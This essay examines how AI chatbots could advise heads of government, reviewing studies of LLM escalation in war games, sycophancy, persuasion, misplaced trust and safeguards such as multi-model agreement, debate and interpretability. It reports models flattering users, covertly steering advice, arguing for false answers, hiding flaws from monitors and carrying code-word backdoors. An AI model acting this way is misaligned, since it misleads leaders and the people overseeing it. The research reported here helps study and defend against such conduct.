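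Trump's high opinion of Grok also rests on little evidence. Maduro had been unpopular for years, so even a mediocre adviser would probably have got this question right. Suppose a good adviser answers such an easy question correctly 90 per cent of the time and a mediocre one 80 per cent. If a president initially thinks he is equally likely to have either, one correct answer should raise his estimate of the chance that his adviser is good from 50 to only 53 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.7). Predicting who would govern Venezuela afterwards would have been harder, and Eisenhower asked his officers that kind of question about a defeated Russia.

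### The request for the records

On 28 October two Democratic congressmen, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump about the report. In the letter, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) argued that anything he or his staff typed into a chatbot on official business, and any answer they received, belonged to the United States, and that the law required him to preserve it. They asked for a briefing by 11 November. According to Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026), they also asked whether the companies could train their models on what officials typed, and what stopped officials from entering classified information. A White House official told Politico that the administration keeps all the records the law requires.

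Raskin and Garcia wrote in partisan language, days before the midterm elections. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, noted that they would be in line to chair the House judiciary and oversight committees if their party won. It did, and it takes control of the House in January 2027.

The congressmen's best argument was about who controls the adviser. They recalled that Musk had Grok changed in 2025 to make it less "politically correct", and that in July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A president can learn over several years to correct for a general who always asks for too many missiles, but a company can change a chatbot's leanings overnight without telling him. The Venezuelan case, however, is a poor example of an owner's interests shaping advice. The letter stressed Musk's business in China, one of Maduro's closest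 allies, but an answer slanted to please China would have discouraged the raid.

The records would be worth having whatever the congressmen's motives. Historians have to compare the dates of speeches, editorials and meetings to judge whether Song Jian's projections influenced the Chinese leadership. A chatbot's log can contain the exact wording and time of each question and answer.

### Other leaders and the armed forces

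Other politicians have been more open about using AI. In March 2023 Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, presented an AI system called Ion as an honorary adviser that would tell the government what citizens were saying online. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. Critics replied that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. The magazine *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to get the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

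Military cases are more serious. Raskin and Garcia cited a CNN report about an intelligence document that said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the document relied on a chatbot's mistaken identification of the cargo. This is better evidence of AI affecting a decision than the Grok story, because officials found a specific mistake and knew it had nearly led to an interception.

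The congressmen also cited a report that overreliance on AI contributed to an American strike on an Iranian school, which killed at least 123 children. Neither case is known to have involved Grok.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have had language models play governments to study how the models handle a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an influential experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each game, one model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none de-escalated the conflict. The most aggressive was GPT-4-Base, the only one that had not been trained further on people's ratings of its answers.

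A second team, led by Benjamin Jensen, tested seven models on 400 scenarios and found large differences among them. Llama 3.1 8B chose escalation far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. An official who picks a model for its price or speed may therefore get a more hawkish adviser.

Elbaum and Panter tested whether an ordinary user could restrain a model. They repeated the first experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each action from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They changed either the wording of the instructions or the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, and ran ten games with each version.

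| Change to the model's instructions or settings | Average escalation score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its aims against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

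With no changes, the countries took about six nuclear actions over the ten games. They took none when the instructions included a request for thoughts on de-escalation. Tension still rose during those games, but the score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. They deliberately chose a poorly trained model, reasoning that methods that could restrain it should also work on better ones.

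They tested only one model, however, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. An adviser that always recommended doing nothing would score very well, even when that advice was wrong.

The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Each addition to the instructions was under 50 words, in a text of about 1,800, and one cut the score by more than half. An aide who wanted a tougher recommendation could presumably get it just as easily. The president would see the recommendation but might never see the instructions, much as Chinese officials saw Song's figure of 4 billion people without asking why he had assumed three children per woman.

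Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, ran a nuclear crisis game with more capable models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), named after Schelling's book, he reports that threats more often led opponents to escalate in response than to comply. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in those with a deadline.

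Threats had also failed in the Pentagon's games about Vietnam. But the officials who played Schelling's Berlin games in 1961 were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and Payne's models showed little of that reluctance. A model that plays a government has to choose an action every turn, while an adviser can recommend waiting or set out several options, so his result does not mean that a chatbot would advise a president to use nuclear weapons. The effect of deadlines still matters, because leaders have the least time to check advice when a crisis has a deadline.

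### Flattery and decisions

A model might also simply agree with the leader. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to support what its user already thinks or wants. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; published in *Science* in March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

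Cheng and colleagues then tested how flattery affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one adjusted not to flatter. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to try to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, which may give companies a reason to offer models that flatter.

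That experiment compared flattering AI with blunter AI, so it did not show whether people would have decided better without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included that comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a choice of direction in each of ten tasks, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

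The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. For example, people who lean towards generosity might give a stranger $60, and those who lean the other way $20. If advice moved the first group to $55 and the second to $27, the gap would shrink from $40 to $28. The actual gap shrank by 0.22 standard deviations on average, a modest but clear effect. People also became slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent had expected the gap to grow.

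This is probably because people expect flattery and allow for it. If a chatbot rates every plan two points too high on a scale of ten, a user who knows this can subtract two to correct it. Unlike the general who wanted 100 extra missiles, a chatbot with a fixed slant does not exaggerate more when users discount its ratings. The correction fails when the flattery is stronger than the user expects. In the experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by less, though it did not widen it compared with having no chatbot. People who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less often.

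Users also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Cheng and colleagues made a different comparison, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. People may prefer an agreeable chatbot to one that tells them they were wrong, and still dislike one that agrees more than they are used to.

### Yarhi-Milo's warning

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University who studies how leaders judge their adversaries, thinks AI could make leaders' biases worse. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), she warns of AI "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

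Conlon and Schwardmann's result is evidence against one version of this, in which a chatbot pushes each user further towards what he already favours. But a leader's assumptions can also affect the advice through the way he words the question. In the experiment, everyone worked from the same accurate description of each problem, written by the researchers, whereas a leader or his aide describes the problem himself. If Walt Rostow had asked a chatbot in 1964 which North Vietnamese factories to threaten first, it could have given him a well-reasoned list without questioning his belief that Ho Chi Minh cared most about factories. Everyone in Washington who shared that belief could have received the same list, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

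Yarhi-Milo's point about authority is also plausible. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident that they had made the best decision, even in tasks with no correct answer. This confidence is harmless if the advice improved the decision, but a leader who received wrong advice might feel just as confident, and would then be less inclined to listen to anyone who disagreed.

### Following an assistant that is wrong

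Leaders could protect themselves by learning from experience which advisers to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can do this with AI. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

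In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, always wrong, or sometimes right and sometimes wrong, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how many adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
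| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

The 61 per cent figure is surprising because those participants had just watched the assistant get four questions wrong. Afterwards they rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. But they were unsure of their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 per cent of participants would have switched by chance. When participants knew the subject and had seen the assistant fail, few followed its advice.

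The results were more worrying when nobody told the participants the correct answers. An assistant that had always been wrong then persuaded them about as often as one that had always been right. Leaders often get no feedback either. For example, Eisenhower could see whether von Neumann's missile flew, but he had no way to test what deterred the Soviet Union.

A good record can mislead people too. In the first experiment, 24 participants saw the assistant get four questions right and then heard it argue for a false answer, and 23 accepted the false answer. A leader who has seen a model calculate a missile's range correctly might put too much trust in its predictions of what an enemy will do, though the correct calculation is little evidence that those predictions are reliable.

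Jones and colleagues also compared AI with human advisers. Across all the conversations in that experiment, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with the humans 65 per cent. Having been right before made the AI much more persuasive but made little difference for the humans. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of the questions, so the result is weaker evidence of how a chatbot would compare with a president's staff.

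### Out-arguing experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger human opponents. It reports four experiments with a total of 18,978 typed conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

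The AI's advantage came mostly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to short replies at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it and studying its arguments.

These models had instructions to persuade, so the result is more relevant to an official trying to win an argument than to Trump asking Grok a question. An armed service that wanted more bombers could use a model to answer every objection from the budget office, in detail and within seconds. The outcome might then depend partly on which side had the better model. Length alone would not be enough, since Kennan's 79 pages on the hydrogen bomb and Ball's 67 on Vietnam changed neither decision. But they wrote long papers for busy people, while the models gave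 their information in conversation, responding to what the other person had just written.

### From students to heads of government

None of the participants in these experiments governed a country. Jones and colleagues studied American psychology students in three experiments and online participants, who were paid, in the fourth. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to persuade members of the British public. They talked for minutes about questions that would not affect many lives, and the researchers usually measured their views immediately afterwards. A president's decision may go through weeks of meetings, where other people can correct a bad idea or make it worse.

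Some differences should protect a leader. He has intelligence agencies and staff who can check an answer, and politicians are used to dealing with flatterers. AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew the issue well (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people were also harder to persuade when they were confident. That protects a confident leader from bad advice but also makes him harder to correct when he is wrong.

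Other differences make a leader more vulnerable. His officials often pass him the questions they could not settle, so he may be asking about matters he is unsure of. His staff may hesitate to contradict an answer he has praised. He can also choose his model, and a leader who prefers loyal ministers to able ones could choose an agreeable chatbot for the same reason. Nobody in the experiments could both choose a model and make everyone else use it.

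There are only about 200 heads of government, and they are unlikely to take part in randomised trials. Researchers could come closer to studying them by testing the officials who prepare their decisions, as the Joint Chiefs did in the Vietnam war games of 1964. A similar game today could give half the teams an AI adviser that argues for a mistaken assessment, and record how many senior officials notice the mistake.

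## How leaders could rely on advice they cannot check

An official who spots the AI's mistake in such a game can ignore its advice. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, worry about the opposite case, in which the AI is right and nobody can see why. Andrew Hill teaches at the US Army War College and Dustin Blair is an Army officer. They expect AI to propose plans better than a commander's own and, for the same reason, harder to understand. The commander must then act on a plan he does not understand or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who trusts his AI.

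One historical example is General Ulysses Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in 1863. Grant marched his army away from its supply lines. His subordinate William Sherman expected a disaster but followed orders, and the plan worked. In a modern example, the program AlphaGo made a move in a game of Go that experts took for a mistake, and it won the game.

Both examples make the dilemma look easier than it is. Sherman understood Grant's plan but disagreed with it. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn what works by playing against itself repeatedly. Hill and Blair also picked cases where the baffling choice succeeded, but a bad plan would have baffled people just as much.

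A commander cannot solve the problem by asking the AI to explain its advice. Hill and Blair point out that it may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Questioning the AI's logic also slows decisions, as it did for leaders in a simulated crisis over Taiwan, described in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study that Hill and Blair cite.

### Proofs that nobody has read

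Mathematicians already accept AI results that they cannot follow. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, that he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). There was no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the maintainers of Lean (the language the code was written in) and of its main library certified that the proof was correct.

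They could do this because it was a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean rejects any step that does not follow from what came before. If the checker works, even a brilliant liar cannot get a false step accepted, so the reputation and motives of the proof's author don't matter.

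People still have to check a few things themselves. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about an AI's proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code run?
3. Does it prove that statement, without secretly changing a definition or adding an assumption?
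4. Could it be exploiting a bug in Lean?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it lets the numbers be zero. In October OpenAI had released 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. The Riemann proof used a statement that experts had already checked. Volunteers addressed the fourth question by running the proof through several independently written checkers. One checker took under 28 minutes, according to Xinzhiyuan's *The Riemann Hypothesis Reaches Its Grand Finale* (2026), a Chinese news report.

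Some scholars are unhappy with this kind of knowledge. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Buzzard saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people understanding. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has checked but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Lean is an unusually good authority, though, because anyone with a big enough computer can run the same check.

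Most leaders would be content to know that a plan will work without knowing why, but no software can verify a strategy the way it can verify a mathematical proof. Software could confirm the arithmetic of the break-even rule for preventive war, but not how likely a later war was, because nobody could deduce Khrushchev's decisions from axioms. Unlike a proved theorem, a plan can also stop working when the enemy reacts to it, and a commander who never knew why it should work cannot tell when that has happened.

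### Track record

A leader who has no one to check an adviser's reasoning can instead count how often the adviser is right. This works well when there are many decisions and the results are clear.

Suppose a president whose staff are right 70 per cent of the time is deciding whether to switch to an AI. He wants at most a 5 per cent chance of switching if the AI is no better than his staff, and an 80 per cent chance of switching if it is right 80 per cent of the time. To meet both standards, he needs to see the AI's record on about 119 decisions, and should switch if it got at least 92 right. On average, an adviser right 70 per cent of the time would get 83 of the 119 right, and one right 80 per cent of the time would get 95. Luck typically moves either total by four or five, so with many fewer decisions he often could not tell the two apart. The table gives the number of decisions needed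 for other pairs of advisers, using the same standards.

| Present adviser is right | Better adviser is right | Decisions needed to tell them apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | about 8 |
| 70% | 90% | about 26 |
| 70% | 80% | about 119 |
| 75% | 80% | about 440 |

A leader can therefore spot a very good adviser among poor ones fairly quickly, but not the better of two good ones. A president who faced one decision about war every month would need almost ten years, longer than two terms, to observe 119 decisions. An adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time has a 38 per cent chance of getting at least eight of ten decisions right. The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent and that the president eventually learns the right answer to each, which he often does not.

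An AI can build a track record much faster than a person. Carl Shulman, a researcher interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, suggests taking a model trained on text up to 2021 and asking it what happened in 2022. It could also forecast the careers of a million workers, whose lives are mostly independent of one another. But Shulman points out that there is only one history of wars and recessions. Once a model has learned from the 2008 recession, its answers about unemployment and health in those years are no longer a fair test, because the recession affected both.

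An AI could have an excellent record on small questions and almost no record on the ones that matter most to a president. Leaders may not notice the difference. Song Jian's success with missiles gave him authority over population policy, but his headline projection there started from the wrong birth rate.

A leader who never learns the right answers may trust an AI when it agrees with him. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a company whose users judge its AI by their own reasoning, which gives the company a reason to build an AI that agrees with them. An AI's track record can also go out of date overnight, because it covers only one version of the model, which the company may replace.

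### Agreement among several AIs

Hill and Blair take their own solution from artillery, where crews fire only when independent calculations of the aim match. They would give the same problem to several AIs with different designs or training data. If the AIs agreed on a plan, it would go to the commander. If they disagreed, people would look for the reason, as gunners correct their aim after seeing where the first shell lands. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) says she does something similar in her academic work, trying several models, preferably from different countries.

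The method's reliability depends on how much the AIs' errors overlap. Suppose that three AIs each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of cases. But if half of each AI's errors come from a cause that misleads all three at once, they are all wrong in just over 5 per cent of cases.

A single AI is wrong one time in 10. When all three AIs agree, their answer is wrong about one time in 730 if their errors are independent, but about one time in 17 if half their errors are shared. With shared errors, the two extra AIs therefore help only a little, and adding a hundred more would not help, because whatever causes the shared errors would mislead them too.

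Different AIs can make the same error for many reasons. Companies train them on much of the same text, and an official would give them all the same intelligence reports and probably the same question, including any flaws in its wording. Human experts have had this problem too. Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND all relied on the same inflated estimates of Soviet missiles.

Independent proof checkers are much safer to rely on than AIs that give strategic advice, because the checkers all apply the same fixed rules of logic. The AIs have no such rules, so their agreement shows only that they reason alike. Hill and Blair did not test the method they propose.

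The method also works badly for the brilliant plans that worried Hill and Blair. If one AI proposes the march on Vicksburg and two propose something conventional, the commander must choose without being able to tell which is right. He cannot try the plan and then restart the war, as gunners can fire a shell and see where it lands. He can still learn from the disagreement, with little effort and before he acts, that at least one AI is wrong.

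### Opposed advisers

A leader could also have two AIs debate in front of him. Shulman argues for this on the grounds that following an argument is easier than finding it. A weaker AI that a government trusts could cross-examine a stronger one it does not trust, demanding evidence until the stronger one either proved its point or contradicted itself. Shulman would test the procedure by training a strong AI to lie and seeing whether the weaker one caught the lies. In an early experiment of this kind, Redwood Research had GPT-4 hide flaws in computer programs and tried various ways of catching them. According to Shulman, the methods helped but were not perfect.

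Two copies of the same AI model could meet one of George's conditions for multiple advocacy, which is that the advisers are equally skilled. Human advisers almost never meet it, and Betts objected that a president cannot make them equally skilled. With AIs, the president can also give both copies the same information and hold them to the same short word limit. The limit matters because AI lost its advantage over well-prepared human debaters when it had to write short replies at human speed.

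Arguments about strategy seldom come down to a step that anyone can check. When the dispute is about a computer program, the questioner can narrow it to one line and run that line. A debate in 1964 about bombing North Vietnam would have come down to whether Ho Chi Minh cared more about his factories or about uniting the country, and cross-examining an AI could not have settled that. But the president would at least have known which assumption he was relying on.

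Two copies of a model debating each other may also overlook the same thing. Eisenhower built his policy from the three Solarium strategies, but no team argued that the country might be unable to afford them. He noticed the gap because he was already concerned about the cost. A leader who has no view of his own needs someone to ask which arguments are missing, and two debaters defending assigned positions do not do that.

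### Exposing the assumptions

A leader can ask what would have to be true for the advice to be right. The adviser lists the assumptions and values behind the advice, changes them one at a time, and reports which changes reverse the recommendation. R-266, the RAND study of bomber bases, passed this test because its recommendation did not change with the number of Soviet bombs. The case for preventive war failed it because the advice depended on a probability that nobody knew, as the break-even rule showed.

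Wohlstetter's team needed months to compare a few cases, while an aide could ask an AI model the same question hundreds of times in an afternoon. The aide could also test how the answer changes with how much the president values foreign lives, or how much worse he thinks it is to start a war than to risk one. A president is entitled to make these judgments himself, but a recommendation alone doesn't show him which ones it depends on.

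Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, suggest a related test for flattery. If a president asks how likely an enemy is to give way under bombing, the answer should not depend on what he hopes. If the AI's estimate is 60 per cent when he claims to favour bombing and 40 per cent when he claims to oppose it, his stated preference has moved the estimate by 20 points. Egorov and Sonin propose varying the user's stated preferences and stated beliefs separately, and show that this can reveal how strongly the AI's advice responds to the facts, even when nobody can change the facts themselves. A leader could not have tested Kennan this way, because Kennan would have remembered the first conversation.

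But nobody can vary an assumption until somebody notices it. Varying the numbers in Russell's argument would not have added the possibility of peaceful coexistence, which he had left out. An AI may also fail to list the assumption that matters most, especially if the question already contains it. Even if it lists every assumption, the president has to judge the ones that no evidence settles.

### Looking inside the model

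The remaining approach is to examine the AI's reasoning directly. Many models write out steps before they answer, and those steps may contain an invented fact or a gap in the argument that a reader can find. Konrad Kellen similarly learned more from RAND's Vietnam interviews by reading past a prisoner's first answer.

But those written steps may not be what produced the answer, so researchers also study the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works. Shulman hopes they will learn to find the concepts a model uses to predict what will happen, and to separate them from output shaped to please people. Political opponents could then examine their own models in the same way, and if the models gave the same answers, both sides would have a reason to believe them. He compares this to scientists of different religions agreeing about the age of the dinosaurs.

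As of December 2026, researchers can translate some of a large model's internal activity into words, but they still cannot give a complete account of how it reaches a decision. Their tools can provide an extra warning that something is wrong, but they are not reliable enough to be the main reason for trusting a model's advice about a war.

A tool that could read an AI model perfectly would show whether the model was honest, which would help a great deal against flattery and deceit. But an honest adviser can still be wrong. The members of the Gaither panel were honest, and they planned for Soviet missiles that did not exist.

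### Would leaders want honest advice?

These safeguards matter only if leaders use them. Shulman thinks they will want honest AI, because a leader who misunderstands the world gets bad results and may lose power. His main example is the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost more than $10 trillion. Local officials in Wuhan may have held back bad news to protect their careers. Shulman thinks an AI could have told China's top leaders how badly an outbreak would hurt them, and given the local officials advice they could safely follow. He adds that politicians could cite a trusted AI to deflect blame for unpopular decisions. But they would then be using the advice as justification, which would protect them just as well when the AI was wrong.

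Shulman is less sure how anyone would know that an AI was honest. If officials ask ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, and it recommends rules that suit OpenAI, they have good reason to be suspicious. A model may also contain a backdoor, hidden training that makes it behave normally until it receives a special signal. He warns that an army's AI systems could stop working for it when a contractor gave a code word. Reading the source code is not enough to rule this out, and a country that is behind in AI may not be allowed to see the code.

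Shulman also accepts that many people prefer news that flatters them. People will accept a flattering source if it looks honest, which is why the Soviet party's newspaper was called *Pravda*, or "truth". A regime that trained its AI to produce loyal citizens might end up with leaders who believed the regime's own propaganda. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve what people know. The Cold War only partly supports this, since even Eisenhower wanted realistic numbers about Soviet missiles but not about war damage.

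Egorov and Sonin, who earlier explained why insecure rulers prefer mediocre ministers, model an AI that aims both to be accurate and to make its user feel good, so its answers lean towards what the user would like to believe. In Conlon and Schwardmann's simpler model, a user who expects flattery can correct for it completely. In Egorov and Sonin's model, he still learns less, because the AI's answers respond less to the facts.

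Suppose an honest AI would rate a good plan 8 out of 10 and a bad one 4. A flattering AI that rated them 10 and 6 would do no harm to a user who knew to subtract two. But if it rated them 8 and 7, the gap would be small enough to get lost in the ordinary variation between answers, and subtracting would not recover the lost information.

The model also implies that the distortion matters most when a user's wishes conflict with his beliefs, and least when they match. A president who wants to bomb and is sure it will work hardly needs reassurance, but if he suspects it will fail, as Johnson seems to have done, the AI has more reason to mislead him. Better-informed users get more accurate and less slanted advice, which is a good reason for a president to keep his human experts.

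In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) asks when an organisation should let an AI make decisions instead of only advising. In one of his examples, the AI is 90 per cent confident in its recommendation to a technology firm, the firm's team is 60 per cent confident in its own judgement, and the team follows the AI 80 per cent of the time. Gans calculates that the advice is worth 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 53 per cent, of what the firm would gain by letting the AI decide.

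That figure looks too low. A recommendation that is right 90 per cent of the time is just as likely to be right when a doubtful team follows it. Gans himself assumes this when he calculates the chance of a correct choice earlier in the paper. On that basis, the advice is worth 80 per cent as much as control, and the firm loses value only when the team ignores it.

Gans's broader result is that an AI needs formal power least where it has the most data, because people there can see that it performs well and they follow its advice. Where decisions depend on judgement, people ignore it more often, so giving it control would change more. This does not show that an AI should control decisions about war, because the model assumes that an AI that is 90 per cent confident is right 90 per cent of the time, and a leader has too few wars to check that. People may have good reason to ignore an AI's advice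 about war, since nobody can tell whether it is sound. Gans himself would leave decisions that depend on judgement to people, with AI as an adviser, and he admits that he simply presumed the contrast between analytical machines and intuitive humans.

### Where the comparison with the strategists fails

All five safeguards have some precedent among human advisers, but AI differs from those advisers in ways that change how well the safeguards work.

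Wohlstetter was one man, and Kennan disagreed with him, whereas many offices can consult copies of the same AI model. If the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House all use the same model, a single mistake can reach the president through all three and look like three separate opinions. A foreign government that uses the model can ask it what advice Washington is likely to be getting. But copies also let a leader run experiments. He can put a question to a fresh copy that has no record of his earlier conversations, which makes it much easier to expose flattery and hidden assumptions.

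AI is also much faster. Hales writes that people needed about 20 work-years to produce a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about stacking spheres, while Anthropic's AI produced one for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Air Force did not act on the bomber-base study until more than two years after requesting it, and its officers used that time to look for mistakes. Hill and Blair fear that human oversight will either slow AI down to human speed or turn into rubber-stamping. Rubber-stamping is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. A government can avoid some of this by using AI before a crisis, when there is still time to question its results.

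AI advice is even harder to judge because AI can out-argue champion debaters. A leader who finds the advice convincing therefore has weaker evidence that it is good than if a human adviser had convinced him.

The company that develops an AI adviser may also have its own interests, and it can change the AI's advice by altering a setting. The Air Force paid for RAND's work but had no such control over what Wohlstetter thought.

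Finally, the model's advice may be biased in a way that nobody chose. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer their advice towards their own opinions. A president who knows that a general always wants 100 missiles too many can allow for it, but he cannot correct for a bias he has not discovered. Human advisers hid their motives too, but they had a strong reason to want to be right because they would have had to live through the wars they gave advice about.
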